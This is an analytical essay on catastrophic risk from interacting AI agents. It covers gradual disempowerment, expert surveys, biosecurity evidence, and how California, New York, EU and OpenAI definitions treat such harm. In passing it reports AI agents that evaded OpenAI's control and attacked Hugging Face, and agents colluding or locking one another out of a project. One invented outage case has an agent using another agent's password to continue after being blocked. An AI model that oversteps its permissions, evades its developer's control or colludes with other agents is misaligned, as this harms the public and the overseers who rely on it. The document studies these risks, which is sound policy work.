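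An invented example shows how slow damage can create a tipping point. Suppose AI systems add 5 units of damage to a society's institutions each year. The society repairs 40% of its total damage each year when damage is near zero, but damaged institutions are worse at repair, so this share falls steadily to zero as the total reaches 100 units. The damage levels off at about 15 units, and only a shock that pushed it past 85 would start a runaway decline. If AI systems add 9 units a year instead, the damage levels off at 34 and the tipping point drops to 66, so a shock of 32 units is enough to start the decline, compared with 71 before. Above 10 units a year, repairs can't keep up and the decline starts without a shock.

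Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She says the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast but weaker evidence that it lasts, because the same connections helped distribute vaccines, and world output passed its 2019 level in 2021.

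### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither a collapse nor an AI system that wants power. They argue that:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
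3. AI systems that do the work better and more cheaply remove that need, and they weaken votes and purchases too.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when rich companies use their money to shape the law.
6. People eventually lose the ability to influence what happens, and perhaps even to secure food and shelter.

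The second step is the most important to the argument. A government can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, because soldiers can refuse orders, but a government with automated police and weapons would not have this worry. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens' taxes because they have income from oil or similar sources. In the US economy, wages have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Both figures could fall a long way if AI systems did most of the work.

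They describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but make a smaller share of decisions. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

Each agent in this account may do exactly what its owner asks, but the results can combine to cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk with no single defining event. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk comes after release, in how societies integrate AI and make sure people's needs are met.

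### What would make the change permanent

In the invented example, a society past its tipping point could still recover if it cut the yearly damage quickly enough. Three obstacles could prevent that cut and make the decline permanent.

| Obstacle | Why people could not go back | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Switching the systems off would cut off food, income or medical care | Essential services no longer have a way to operate without AI |
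| Loss of skills | Too few people can still do the work or check it | Employers stop training beginners, and experts do worse without AI |
| Competition | Whoever stops first loses customers or military strength | Countries relax their rules to attract automated companies |

Critch's argument relies mainly on dependence and competition. Kulveit and colleagues rely on all three, and they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that give up the economic benefits would lose ground to those that don't. Kasirzadeh's argument depends least on competition, but it requires the damage to reach everywhere, because an unharmed region could help rebuild the rest.

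There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign clinics at random, so something else may have caused the drop, and practice might restore the skill. Restoring it would be much harder in a profession that had stopped training people for a generation.

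Early signs of harm to a whole society are harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output that goes to wages, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without human supervision, and the role of AI in lobbying and lawmaking. Some of these measures would give false alarms. For example, the wage share in US business fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in the early 2010s, long before language models could do office work.

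Growth and living standards would mislead in the opposite direction, since both could rise while people lost influence. In the invented example, damage looks stable until just before the end, but recovery slows as AI systems add more damage. A small extra disturbance takes about two years to halve when they add 5 units of damage a year, and about five years when they add 9. Measuring how long institutions take to recover from ordinary shocks might therefore give an earlier warning than measuring the damage.

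### Whether there would be time to correct it

Slow harm leaves time to notice and respond, whereas a pathogen does not. The best-known case for expecting AI's effects to be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It treats AI as a technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how fast people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

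For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and adapt to harm that nobody predicted. They also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about how AI would develop but mostly wrong about its social effects. His record is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about companies and states in the 2040s, including reassuring ones.

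Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still worry about a one-in-twenty chance of something much worse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that they underrate how much superintelligent AI could change. Kulveit and colleagues can accept slow diffusion, because their argument assumes gradual progress. They argue that the means of correction, such as elections and strikes, would weaken during the decades that diffusion takes.

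History suggests that whether people stop a slow harm depends more on how hard it is to stop than on how much time they have. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which few companies made and which had workable substitutes. They have known about climate change for about as long, yet emissions have kept rising because almost everyone uses fossil fuels. Pricing software is relatively easy to give up, like the ozone-destroying chemicals, but a network of automated companies that people relied on for food would be hard to shut down, as fossil fuels are.

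People may also resist well before they have lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Workers have organised against disruptive technology since the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the European Union and China to control AI more tightly than the United States, so he thinks a uniform global loss of influence is unlikely.

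A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most effective early, when the danger is hardest to demonstrate. Resistance is not always peaceful, and Jedlička thinks conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

### Shares and votes

Economists suggest that people could replace lost wages with profits by owning part of the AI companies, directly or through a public fund. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Citizens who lose their jobs can still vote for taxes and transfers.

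Owning capital protects people's income better than it protects their influence. Suppose AI-related capital earns 10% a year and its largest owners reinvest everything, while ordinary households spend half of their return. After 30 years the households' capital has grown more than fourfold, but their share of the total has fallen by three-quarters. They would be much richer but have much less influence, which is relative disempowerment. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on whether the majority owners leave them alone.

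Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution only moves the problem, because people who live on payments from the state would depend on its goodwill, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

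The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. A 2011 study by Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no such effect. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. Its example supports the economists where institutions are sound. But even oil states need human officials and soldiers, so their history can't show what happens when a state needs neither.

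### Slow harm and the word "irremediable"

Overcharging by pricing agents does not meet OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because it is gradual and courts can stop it. A permanent loss of human influence would meet the criterion, even if it took 50 years.

It is hard to decide when to apply the criterion. People could still change course for most of those 50 years, so a developer that looked only at the present would class the harm as remediable every year until it was too late. It makes more sense to judge the outcome at the end of the threat model, as OpenAI already does for pathogens that nobody has yet made. By that standard, gradual disempowerment meets the criterion if the argument for it holds. Like most interaction risks, it would still be hard to measure before a model's release.

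## How likely catastrophic outcomes are, and how good the estimates are

AI agents have caused too few large failures to calculate a rate from past cases, which is the core of the objection that interaction risks are speculative. Researchers have asked experts to estimate probabilities instead, and one large survey, published in June 2026, covers multi-agent risks by name.

### What the expert panel estimated

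For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 panellists completed all of them.

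For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Panellists scored each risk under two scenarios: "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

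Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With mitigations, both estimates fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

The definition of multi-agent risks covered conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures, and security weaknesses that come from connecting agents, so the category is close to interaction risk. With mitigations, the panel put every risk above 5% and only five, not including this one, above 10%, so its estimate for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%. Under business as usual, the estimate was at most about 20%, because mitigations lowered no risk by more than 10 points.

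Multi-agent risks were not among the five that Saeri and colleagues ranked most severe, but that is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. The ranking used average severity on a scale of 1 to 5, and the top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. They included false information, which had a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but not AI systems that pursue their own goals, which had a chance of about 17%.

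Panellists may also have counted some harm from interacting agents under other headings. One wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Someone with that view would probably have put a swarm attack under weapons and cyberattacks, and a gradual loss of influence under loss of human agency. Others saw interaction itself as the main danger. One expected people to lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. Another worried less about the first extremely capable AI system than about many such systems working together.

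### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten types of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. According to the research group MIT FutureTech, panellists had to use the highest level any one type reached. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths therefore counted as much as a million deaths.

Those two thresholds are far from equivalent. US agencies value each life saved at about $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. A panellist who gave 10 points to catastrophe may have been thinking of a pandemic, a market crash or the end of privacy. The opening of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions",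 without mentioning that a financial loss alone would qualify.

The panel's levels also don't match the severity bars in laws and frameworks.

| Severity bar | Its death threshold on the panel's scale | Its money threshold on the panel's scale |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion) | Substantial, the middle level | Severe, the second-highest level |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, low end (2,000 deaths or $200 billion) | Severe | Catastrophic |

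An event that killed 100,000 people would far exceed OpenAI's threshold but would not count as a catastrophe in the survey, while a $120 billion loss would count in the survey but fall below OpenAI's threshold. As a guide to the harm that OpenAI's framework covers, the panel's estimates could therefore be too low if that harm is mostly deaths, or too high if it is mostly financial.

The scale also had a gap between severe losses, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which began at $100 billion, so Hurricane Maria's $90 billion in losses would not have fit any level. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some kinds of damage, such as cybercrime, already exceed $10 billion every year.

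### Why the averages are weak evidence

The percentages are averages of people's beliefs, so a few high answers can raise them a lot. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other two put it at 50%. The average is 11.6%, although most of the group thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that panellists disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and three rounds of discussion did not settle the disagreement.

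The published margins of error don't capture this problem. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might have changed with a different selection of similar experts, not how far such experts might be from the truth.

The estimates also depend on who answered. Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and 109 claimed it for multi-agent risks. People who choose to study a danger usually think it is serious. Only a fifth of the 826 people invited through trackable channels completed the survey. Many of the rest of the panel came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Experts who thought AI risk was overblown had less reason to complete three rounds of questions.

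The question was also ambiguous. The United States has had two banking crises in the past hundred years that led to deep recessions, in the 1930s and in 2008. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 10%. AI agents may well be doing much of the trading when it happens, so a panellist who counted any crisis in which agents played a part could give a figure near 10%. One who thought agents made crises a tenth more likely, and counted only that increase, would say 1%. The 1% figure is closer to OpenAI's net new criterion.

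It would also be wrong to combine the figures for different risks, because the risks overlap and share causes. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the panel never estimated the combined probability of the risks it studied.

The last round ended about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the panel estimated multi-agent risks without the best evidence now available. Some panellists might give different numbers today.

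### What forecasting tournaments found

People with a record of accurate predictions might give better estimates than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually well in earlier competitions, estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate for this happening by 2030 was 0.35%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%.

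Those figures are far below the 5% to 20% for multi-agent risks, but much of the difference comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, which is 800 times the panel's death threshold, and it had no financial threshold. The tournament also reported medians, which a few very high answers barely affect.

The gap between the tournament's two groups is harder to explain away, because they answered the same question and saw each other's arguments, and the experts' estimate was still 35 times higher. Over the longer term, the experts gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%. If the superforecasters were right, and the panel's experts overestimate catastrophe by the same factor of 35, a 10% estimate should be about 0.3%.

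The superforecasters have not proved more reliable than the experts on AI, however. They gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so they may also have underestimated the harm it could cause, though their estimates of catastrophic risk could still be right.

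Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is very close to OpenAI's threshold. But an order of magnitude is a large difference, so estimates of 15% and 1.5% would count as agreeing.

Even a large error in the panel's estimates might not change what a careful organisation should do. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's largest dams, treats a yearly chance of failure above roughly 1 in 10,000 as a reason to strengthen a dam. The panel's lowest estimates would have to be a hundred times too high to fall to that level, and a dam failure would usually kill far fewer than a million people. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can inspect a dam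 and have records of past failures, while the panel's figures could be wrong by more than a hundredfold and nobody could show it. Still, a small probability alone doesn't justify leaving a risk out, and OpenAI's plausibility criterion sets no minimum probability.

### How strong the evidence is for biological risk

People who object that interaction risks are speculative imply that the risks in the safety frameworks are less so. Biological weapons are the best test of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic both track the risk and researchers have studied it with randomised trials.

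*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the most realistic study of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

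That is four out of 77 people against five out of 76. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

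Other evidence suggests more strongly that AI helps novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. AI clearly helps novices answer hard questions, but no one has shown that this carries over to the laboratory. The models in Hong's trial are also more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of newer ones seems to have appeared, so the trial is weak evidence that current models are safe.

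There is little direct historical evidence for the biological threat either, since no group without a state behind it has killed thousands with a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed 13 people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995, had earlier tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

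| Question | Biological weapons | Interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Has this kind of event passed OpenAI's bar without AI? | Pandemics have; attacks by non-state groups have not | The 2008 financial crisis did; blackouts have only alongside a hurricane |
| Do experiments show that AI contributes? | Yes on written tasks, not clearly in the laboratory | Yes for errors spreading in small teams; results from simulated markets are mixed |
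| Has AI contributed to a real incident? | No publicly known attack | Yes, at Hugging Face, with harm far below both bars |
| Can a developer test for it before release? | Partly, through knowledge tests and trials with novices | Partly, for how agents behave but not for the conditions they will meet |

The evidence for interaction risk does not look much thinner than the evidence for biological risk. Both accounts depend on at least one step that nobody has observed, but the steps differ. A pathogen that spread widely could certainly kill millions, and the uncertainty is about whether AI would help anyone make one. Agents can clearly spread errors and misbehave together already, but it is uncertain whether this could grow into something that kills thousands or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

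The worst case for biological weapons is much larger than for a market crash or blackout, so a developer could reasonably track them on weaker evidence. Wars between AI-advised states and a permanent loss of human influence could be at least as bad as a biological attack, but the evidence that AI agents would cause them is the weakest.

Developers have acted on biological risk without proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from about 30 countries, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nobody has applied that standard to interaction risk. A developer could not rule out that its agents would make a banking crisis worse.

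The same review has no separate risk category for interaction between agents. It treats agents' failures mainly as a reliability problem, and warns that when a system acts by itself, people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. This position is more cautious than the panel's and fits the evidence better than a percentage does.

### Lack of precedent and lack of a test

A risk can be called speculative because it has never happened or because nobody can measure it in advance, and a risk can have one problem without the other. No AI system has rapidly improved itself, but OpenAI tracks that risk because it can test how well a model does AI research. Crashes among automated traders have happened before, but a developer can't measure before release how likely its model is to cause the next one, because it can't know which other agents the model will interact with.

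The lack of a test is therefore a better reason than the lack of a precedent for leaving interaction risk out of safety frameworks. These frameworks link safeguards to test results, so without a test, a developer doesn't know when to apply a safeguard.

Other industries also deal with dangers that they can't measure before release. In 1998 US regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe stomach infection in infants. Trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants were too small to confirm that it could cause a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Doctors reported cases after approval, and because someone was collecting those reports, the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Reid and colleagues noted that companies running AI agents have reasons to keep failures quiet, so similar reports about agents would be harder to collect.

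Banking regulators require the most important banks to hold extra capital, equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets, even though they can't measure how likely a particular bank is to start a crisis. They set the amount using things they can measure, such as a bank's size and its connections to other banks. A developer could similarly track how many agents run on its model, how often they deal with one another, and how often they make the same mistakes as agents on other models. A sharp rise in any of these would be a reason to look more closely, though none would give the probability of a catastrophe.

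Some behaviour can also be measured before release, such as how often an agent accepts another's false claim or joins in when others cheat. The specialists who answered *Expert Survey* (2025) seem to think such research can succeed. The survey scored research areas by multiplying importance by tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked high. These rankings are judgements about where to spend research money and don't show that the tests already exist.

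The harder problem is deciding what a good result would be. A model that knows less about making pathogens is less dangerous in that respect, but there is no equally simple way to rank how agents behave towards one another. An agent that readily trusts others will spread their errors, but one that distrusts them may treat a harmless agent as a saboteur, as Anthropic's models did when they locked one another out of a shared project. Copying other traders is dangerous in a crash, but refusing to trade can be too. Until researchers know which combinations are safe, any pass mark would be arbitrary.

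That justifies leaving out a numerical threshold for now, but not leaving out the risk, because a developer can run these tests and publish the results before it knows where to set the threshold.

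## Whether such harm would count as a developer's responsibility

If interacting agents caused a catastrophe, a developer could still argue that preventing it was not its job. Markets crashed and power grids failed long before frontier AI existed. Harm that arises between many agents is not caused by any single model. Financial regulators, grid operators and defence ministries are already responsible for preventing crashes, blackouts and wars.

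Responsibility here means a developer's duty to look for a risk and prepare for it. Whether victims could sue is a separate question, which California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave to other laws.

### Old disasters and the net new criterion

On a plain reading, another recession like that of 2008 or blackout like that of 2003 would not meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, since the originals reached that scale without frontier AI. This exclusion is sensible because holding back a model would not have prevented either event, and because a new kind of disaster, unlike these, may have nobody in charge of dealing with it.

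But OpenAI does not apply the idea so strictly to the risks it tracks. At the level it calls High, the biological danger is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known kinds of weapon, and the cyber danger is partly a larger volume of existing attacks. Only the higher level, Critical, requires a threat without precedent. If more frequent attacks of a familiar kind can count, more frequent banking crises might count too.

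Suppose AI agents raised the yearly chance of a recession like 2008's from 2% to 2.2%. If such a recession costs $600 billion in lost output, the increase would cost $1.2 billion a year on average. A 0.2% yearly chance of a new kind of disaster of the same size would cost just as much.

A defender of the criterion can reply that biological weapons meet it because frontier AI might let novices make them, something they could not do before. A market crash usually has no such person behind it, so the criterion's wording about actors and cost doesn't fit it well.

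They fit better if someone sets off a crash on purpose. A false news story costs almost nothing to plant, and thousands of trading agents might act on it. A similar trick worked in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes as people checked the story and found it was false. Agents would add something new only if they turned such a trick into a lasting fall, which has not happened.

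Whether an outcome counts as new also depends on how a developer describes it. A $200 billion banking crisis is not new, but one that spread through the banks before a central bank could meet would be. OpenAI's wording mentions scale, actor and cost only as examples, so speed could count too.

### What California's law covers

SB 53 has no net new test, but it is narrower than its severity bar suggests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, contains the full definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must also meet these conditions:

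1. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
2. The harm arises from a "single incident".
3. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of the following:
   - gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
   - acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
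   - evades the control of its developer or user.

The first condition requires only a material contribution to the harm, which weakens the argument that no single model caused it. The law does not define "materially". California judges tell juries in injury cases that a cause must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only one. If a court borrowed that test, two developers whose agents jointly caused a disaster could both meet the condition, while one developer among fifty might not. The argument also fails when thousands of agents run on the same faulty model, because then one model did cause the harm.

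The list of conduct excludes far more interaction risks. An agent that sells shares in a panic commits none of the listed acts, even if the resulting crash costs $500 billion. Market manipulation is not on the list either, although prosecutors might be able to treat some of it as theft by false pretense. The July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, was an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded OpenAI's control. It fell outside the definition only because it did too little damage.

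The single-incident condition was looser in an earlier draft, which covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. If cooperating agents committed a thousand thefts of $2 million each over six months, the draft could have treated them as one scheme worth $2 billion. The enacted law might treat them as a thousand separate incidents, each far too small to count. The draft also covered models that helped people carry out cyberattacks, whereas the enacted law covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful oversight.

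The law has several exclusions:

- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** This removes most uses by the US military. A separate clause says that the law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.
- **Harm in combination with other software.** This applies only if the model did not materially contribute, so it adds little to the first condition. A developer could not escape by pointing out that its agent had traded through somebody else's platform.
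- **Information that is publicly available** in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.
- **Loss in the value of equity**, which does not count as damage to property or loss of it.

The equity rule excludes losses from falling share prices, probably including those of investors who sold at the bottom. Unpaid loans and cryptocurrencies are not equity, so losses on them could still count, but only if an agent had also done something on SB 53's list. Three failures like Knight Capital's could therefore cost more than $1 billion without being a catastrophic risk under the law.

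### What New York changed

An amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the law's original definition of serious harm with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also describes the two states' definitions as the same. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

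New York's amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's exclusions and equity rule but differs in three ways that matter for interaction risks. First, it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity "or factor" was responsible for the harm, so a developer could still blame the other agents involved. Second, it puts the oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and lets the office share reports with other government bodies. Third, from 2028 the office must recommend any changes to the law it considers necessary. California's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of catastrophic risk, so New York has an easier route to widening the definition of catastrophic risk.

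### The European definition

Under the EU AI Act, a "systemic risk" is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and use it. The definition sets no number of deaths, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and does not list crimes.

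The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for the most advanced AI models want the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to those models. This requirement works much like OpenAI's net new criterion. Simple trading programs have already caused market crashes, so a developer could argue that a crash is not a risk specific to the most advanced models.

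Those rules are part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. The text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, considering examples such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and threats to economic security.

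The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, its tendency to miscoordinate or conflict with them, and its interactions with them in general. The Code also treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it can set off chain reactions. The possible safeguards it mentions include ways to identify agents, communication protocols made for agents, and tools for monitoring incidents.

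A company that signs the Code therefore has to consider interaction between agents, but it can conclude that this poses no systemic risk. OpenAI's public summary for the Code covers only the four required risks. OpenAI may have considered others in the full version, which the EU's AI Office can read.

### One crash, one outage and one military crisis

Three invented cases show how differently these definitions work.

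In the crash, twenty investment firms use agents that run on the same frontier model. The agents all treat a false report about a bank as true and sell its bonds, staying within their trading limits. Two lenders fail, and their creditors lose $12 billion in a day.

In the outage, repair agents from two developers work from outdated information and delete each other's fixes to the same cloud service. Hospitals lose access to patient records for two days, and 60 patients die.

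In the military crisis, two rival navies use AI advice in a disputed strait. Each system overstates the threat from the other side, officers approve every step, and the resulting battle kills 300 sailors.

| Case | California and New York | EU definition | OpenAI's net new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No, since selling bonds is not on the list of conduct | Arguable, since the impact is large but simpler programs have caused crashes | Probably not, unless speed counts |
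| Outage | No, if the agents kept to their permissions | Probably, if only advanced models can do such repairs | Probably not, since ordinary software has caused long outages |
| Military crisis | No, since people approved each step | Probably not, since the Act exempts purely military systems | No, unless a higher chance of war counts |

The outage is the case where details matter most under California and New York law. If one agent was blocked and used another agent's password to continue, that would look like a cyberattack, or at least like evading the user's control, and the same 60 deaths would then exceed the severity threshold in both states. What the developer had to plan for would therefore depend on which password the agent used, even though the harm to patients would be the same.

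Military use is not always exempt. California's exclusion covers only the US federal government, so it would not apply if another country's navy used an American model. A system that advised a foreign leader to launch a nuclear weapon might count as expert help in "releasing" one, though the drafters probably had terrorists in mind. In Europe, the AI Act still covers a model that a company also sells to civilians, but not a tool that a defence ministry builds on it for purely military use.

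### What developers can see and regulators cannot

Existing authorities know their sectors far better than an AI company does, but a developer can have information they lack. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC required exchanges and brokers to build a shared database of orders in US shares and options. Regulators can use it to find out who sold what and when, but not why, say, twenty firms' AI agents all decided to sell. If the agents ran on the developer's servers, the developer could check whether they had all relied on the same false report. The EU Code's examples of monitoring include this kind of information, such as a model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

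This advantage has limits. A developer cannot see how customers use downloaded copies of its model on their own computers. The United States has a military version of Meta's Llama, and Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had also built a tool on Llama, so one model could advise both sides of a crisis without Meta seeing either use. Many business customers also forbid developers to keep their data. And a developer that studied rival firms' trades together would be handling competitors' private information, a practice that led to lawsuits against RealPage over rents. Counting how many agents act alike in the same minute would be safer than reading what each one does.

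Regulators' access to models varies by sector. Since January 2025, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms has let supervisors inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical, which could include an AI developer. NERC's grid standards in North America bind the grid's users, owners and operators, but not a company that only supplies a model. A defence ministry can demand tests as a condition of buying a model, but it can test only its own side's system.

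The new AI laws do not close these gaps. Developers will report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the financial regulator in New York. The crash above would not fit the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably not have to report it, even to New York's regulator, which is responsible for keeping banks safe.

### The cost of stretching a framework

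Adding a risk to a framework has legal consequences. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and in New York the limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that promised to keep the risk of AI-driven crashes below a level it could not measure might break that promise without knowing, so its lawyers would probably reword the promise to commit the company to very little. Regulators might also relax if they believed the developer had the problem under control.

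The usual safeguards are also poorly suited to these risks. A framework's strongest measure is to restrict or withdraw a model. If a developer switched off twenty firms' trading agents during a crash, it would repeat the mass withdrawal of traders in the 2010 flash crash. Switching off the agents that control hundreds of thousands of home batteries could cause the shock that grid operators fear. Only an exchange can halt a whole market, and only a grid operator can disconnect customers in an orderly way.

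So the argument about existing authorities is strong where it concerns who should lead the response to a crash or a blackout. It is much weaker on the things that only a developer can do. These include:

- releasing changes to a widely used model in stages, so that a fault does not reach every agent on the same day;
- testing how many copies of its model accept the same false report, and giving financial and grid authorities the results;
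- marking its agents so that others can tell which model they run on;
- keeping records of failures between agents and passing serious ones to whichever authority oversees the sector.

A developer could promise each of these and later show whether it had kept the promise, without estimating the chance of a crash. The EU Code leaves room for this approach. Signatories normally have to define measurable risk tiers, but for risks outside the required four, they may set other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. They may also estimate a risk in words instead of numbers.

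In the United States, a developer would mostly be doing this voluntarily, because state laws require its framework to cover only catastrophic risk as they define it. OpenAI already keeps a separate document for commitments that go beyond the law. Staged releases would slow a developer somewhat, and sharing test results might embarrass it.
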